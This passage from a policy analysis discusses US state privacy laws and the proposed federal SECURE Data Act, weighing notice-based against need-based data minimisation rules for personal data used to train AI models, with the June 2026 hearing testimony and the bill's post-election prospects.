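A few state rules mention training directly, but they require disclosure or assessment and do not limit how much data a company may use. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Keyboard users learn more from such a statement than from a notice that gives the purpose as "to develop AI", but a company that includes it may still train on their data.

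California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Since January 2026, its privacy regulations have also required a company to assess the risks before it uses personal information to train certain systems, such as those that make significant decisions about people or recognise faces. That rule would not normally cover a next-word prediction model.

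A 2024 amendment to California's privacy law may matter more in the long run. It confirms that personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it, whereas the Hamburg Commissioner's view is that language models store no personal data. If the keyboard model could reproduce the sentence about Anna's biopsy, it could contain personal information under California law.

Vermont's law will add duties on AI and profiling when it takes effect in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Vermont Privacy Law Raises Compliance Bar, Starting in 2028* (2026).

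### The June 2026 hearing

A House subcommittee examined the SECURE Data Act on 3 June 2026 (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Supporters argued mainly for uniformity. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican chair, objected that Americans' protection depends on which state they live in. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that 21 of the 22 state laws shared one core structure, but that at least 30 amendments were making them diverge and leaving companies with "50 moving goalposts".

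Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce put the cost of fragmented rules at up to $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. Her figures match a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) that covers ten years and assumes every state passes its own law. Most state laws aim to exempt small businesses, according to Solove (2026) in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, so few small shops have to follow all of them.

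Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. He said the US economy had grown to twice the size of Europe's in 20 years. He conceded that this had many causes, including Britain's departure from the EU, and did not estimate how much privacy law had contributed.

More than half the states have no protection for sensitive data. Tyler Bridegan, who used to run privacy enforcement for the Texas Attorney General, argued that the states and the FTC could enforce a single national law together, and that companies would take it more seriously.

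Opponents accepted the need for a national law but considered this one too weak. Fitzgerald said that her eight-year-old son cannot play in his football league unless she installs its app and accepts the terms. She asked whether she should tell him that he cannot play because she does not want her data used to train AI. Under a need-based rule, the app could collect only what it needed to show a match schedule, whatever its terms said.

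In a report on his work in 2024, the Connecticut Attorney General called the notice-based wording of his state's minimisation rule an "exploitable standard". He wrote that a company can justify collecting data it does not need by mentioning the purpose in a notice that may be long, confusing or misleading. He recommended Maryland's rule instead. Connecticut's legislature amended the wording in 2025 to require proportionate collection, but it kept the link to disclosed purposes.

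A single law based on need would be just as uniform as one based on notice, so the argument for uniformity does not favour notice. EPIC was also willing to accept a federal override of state laws in some cases. Fitzgerald explained that it had supported the ADPPA and APRA, which both included an override, because it thought their rules were largely stronger than the states' own. The main question is how strict a national standard has to be to justify giving up the states' power to go further.

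Fitzgerald overstated her case when she claimed that the bill set a weaker standard than the weakest state law. Even a notice-based minimisation duty is more than Utah and Iowa enacted. Her claim that the bill was worse than no federal law is persuasive for people in Maryland and California, but people in states without a privacy law would gain rights to see and delete their data and to refuse its sale. That gain would be temporary if their states would soon have passed similar laws anyway. The loss from the override would last longer, because it would prevent any state from responding to new uses of data, including new kinds of training.

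Enforcement would also be weaker than in many states. Individuals could not sue, and regulators would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before taking action. If the keyboard company had uploaded messages without disclosing that it trained on them, it might try to correct the violation by adding a clause to its notice, then keep the model. If regulators accepted the correction, the FTC could not use the act to seek the model's deletion.

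### What remains of the 2012 proposal

The SECURE Data Act would keep much of the 2012 framework. Consumers could see and correct their data, companies would have to explain their purposes and keep data secure, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. The bill also brings back codes of conduct. According to BillTrack50's *US HR8413* (2026), a company that followed an approved code would be presumed to comply, though a regulator could rebut that presumption. In the 2015 draft, following an approved code was a complete defence.

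The main loss since 2012 is the outside check on a company's purposes. In that year the White House wanted companies to collect only what they needed for purposes that fitted the context, and to dispose of the data afterwards. Section 3(a) of the SECURE Data Act covers only collection, and the company writes the list of purposes. Section 11(b) uses consumers' expectations as a ground for exemption, so the act does not restrict internal operations that are "reasonably aligned with the expectations of a consumer".

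Individual control is also narrower. Consumers could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions, but not of training. The owner of a keyboard built on design A could ask the company to delete uploaded messages, but the company might reply that section 11(b) lets it keep them for internal research. The override of state laws is wider than in 2012, when the administration wanted to displace only inconsistent ones.

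Two of the state laws that the bill would override are closer to the ideas of 2012. Maryland's limit on collection is close to focused collection, and California's test of reasonable expectations is close to respect for context.

### After the November elections

The SECURE Data Act is very unlikely to become law in its present form. In late August 2026, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to committee in April. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of any comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

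Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Frank Pallone is in line to lead the House committee that handles privacy bills, which could be active on the subject, according to Bracy in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. At the June hearing, Pallone called the SECURE Data Act's minimisation section "notice and consent by a different name" and praised the ADPPA and APRA. The next serious federal bill is therefore more likely to be need-based.

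Such a bill would still need the president's signature and Republican votes in the Senate, where most legislation requires 60 of 100 votes. ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (July 2026) warned Democrats that winning a majority would not let them pass a privacy law alone. California's objection to a federal override of state law would also remain, since Democrats from the state had helped to stop the ADPPA.

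New privacy laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have amended theirs. A company that wants to offer the same keyboard nationwide has to design it for the strictest of these states or build different versions. In Maryland, a clause in its privacy policy will not be enough to comply.
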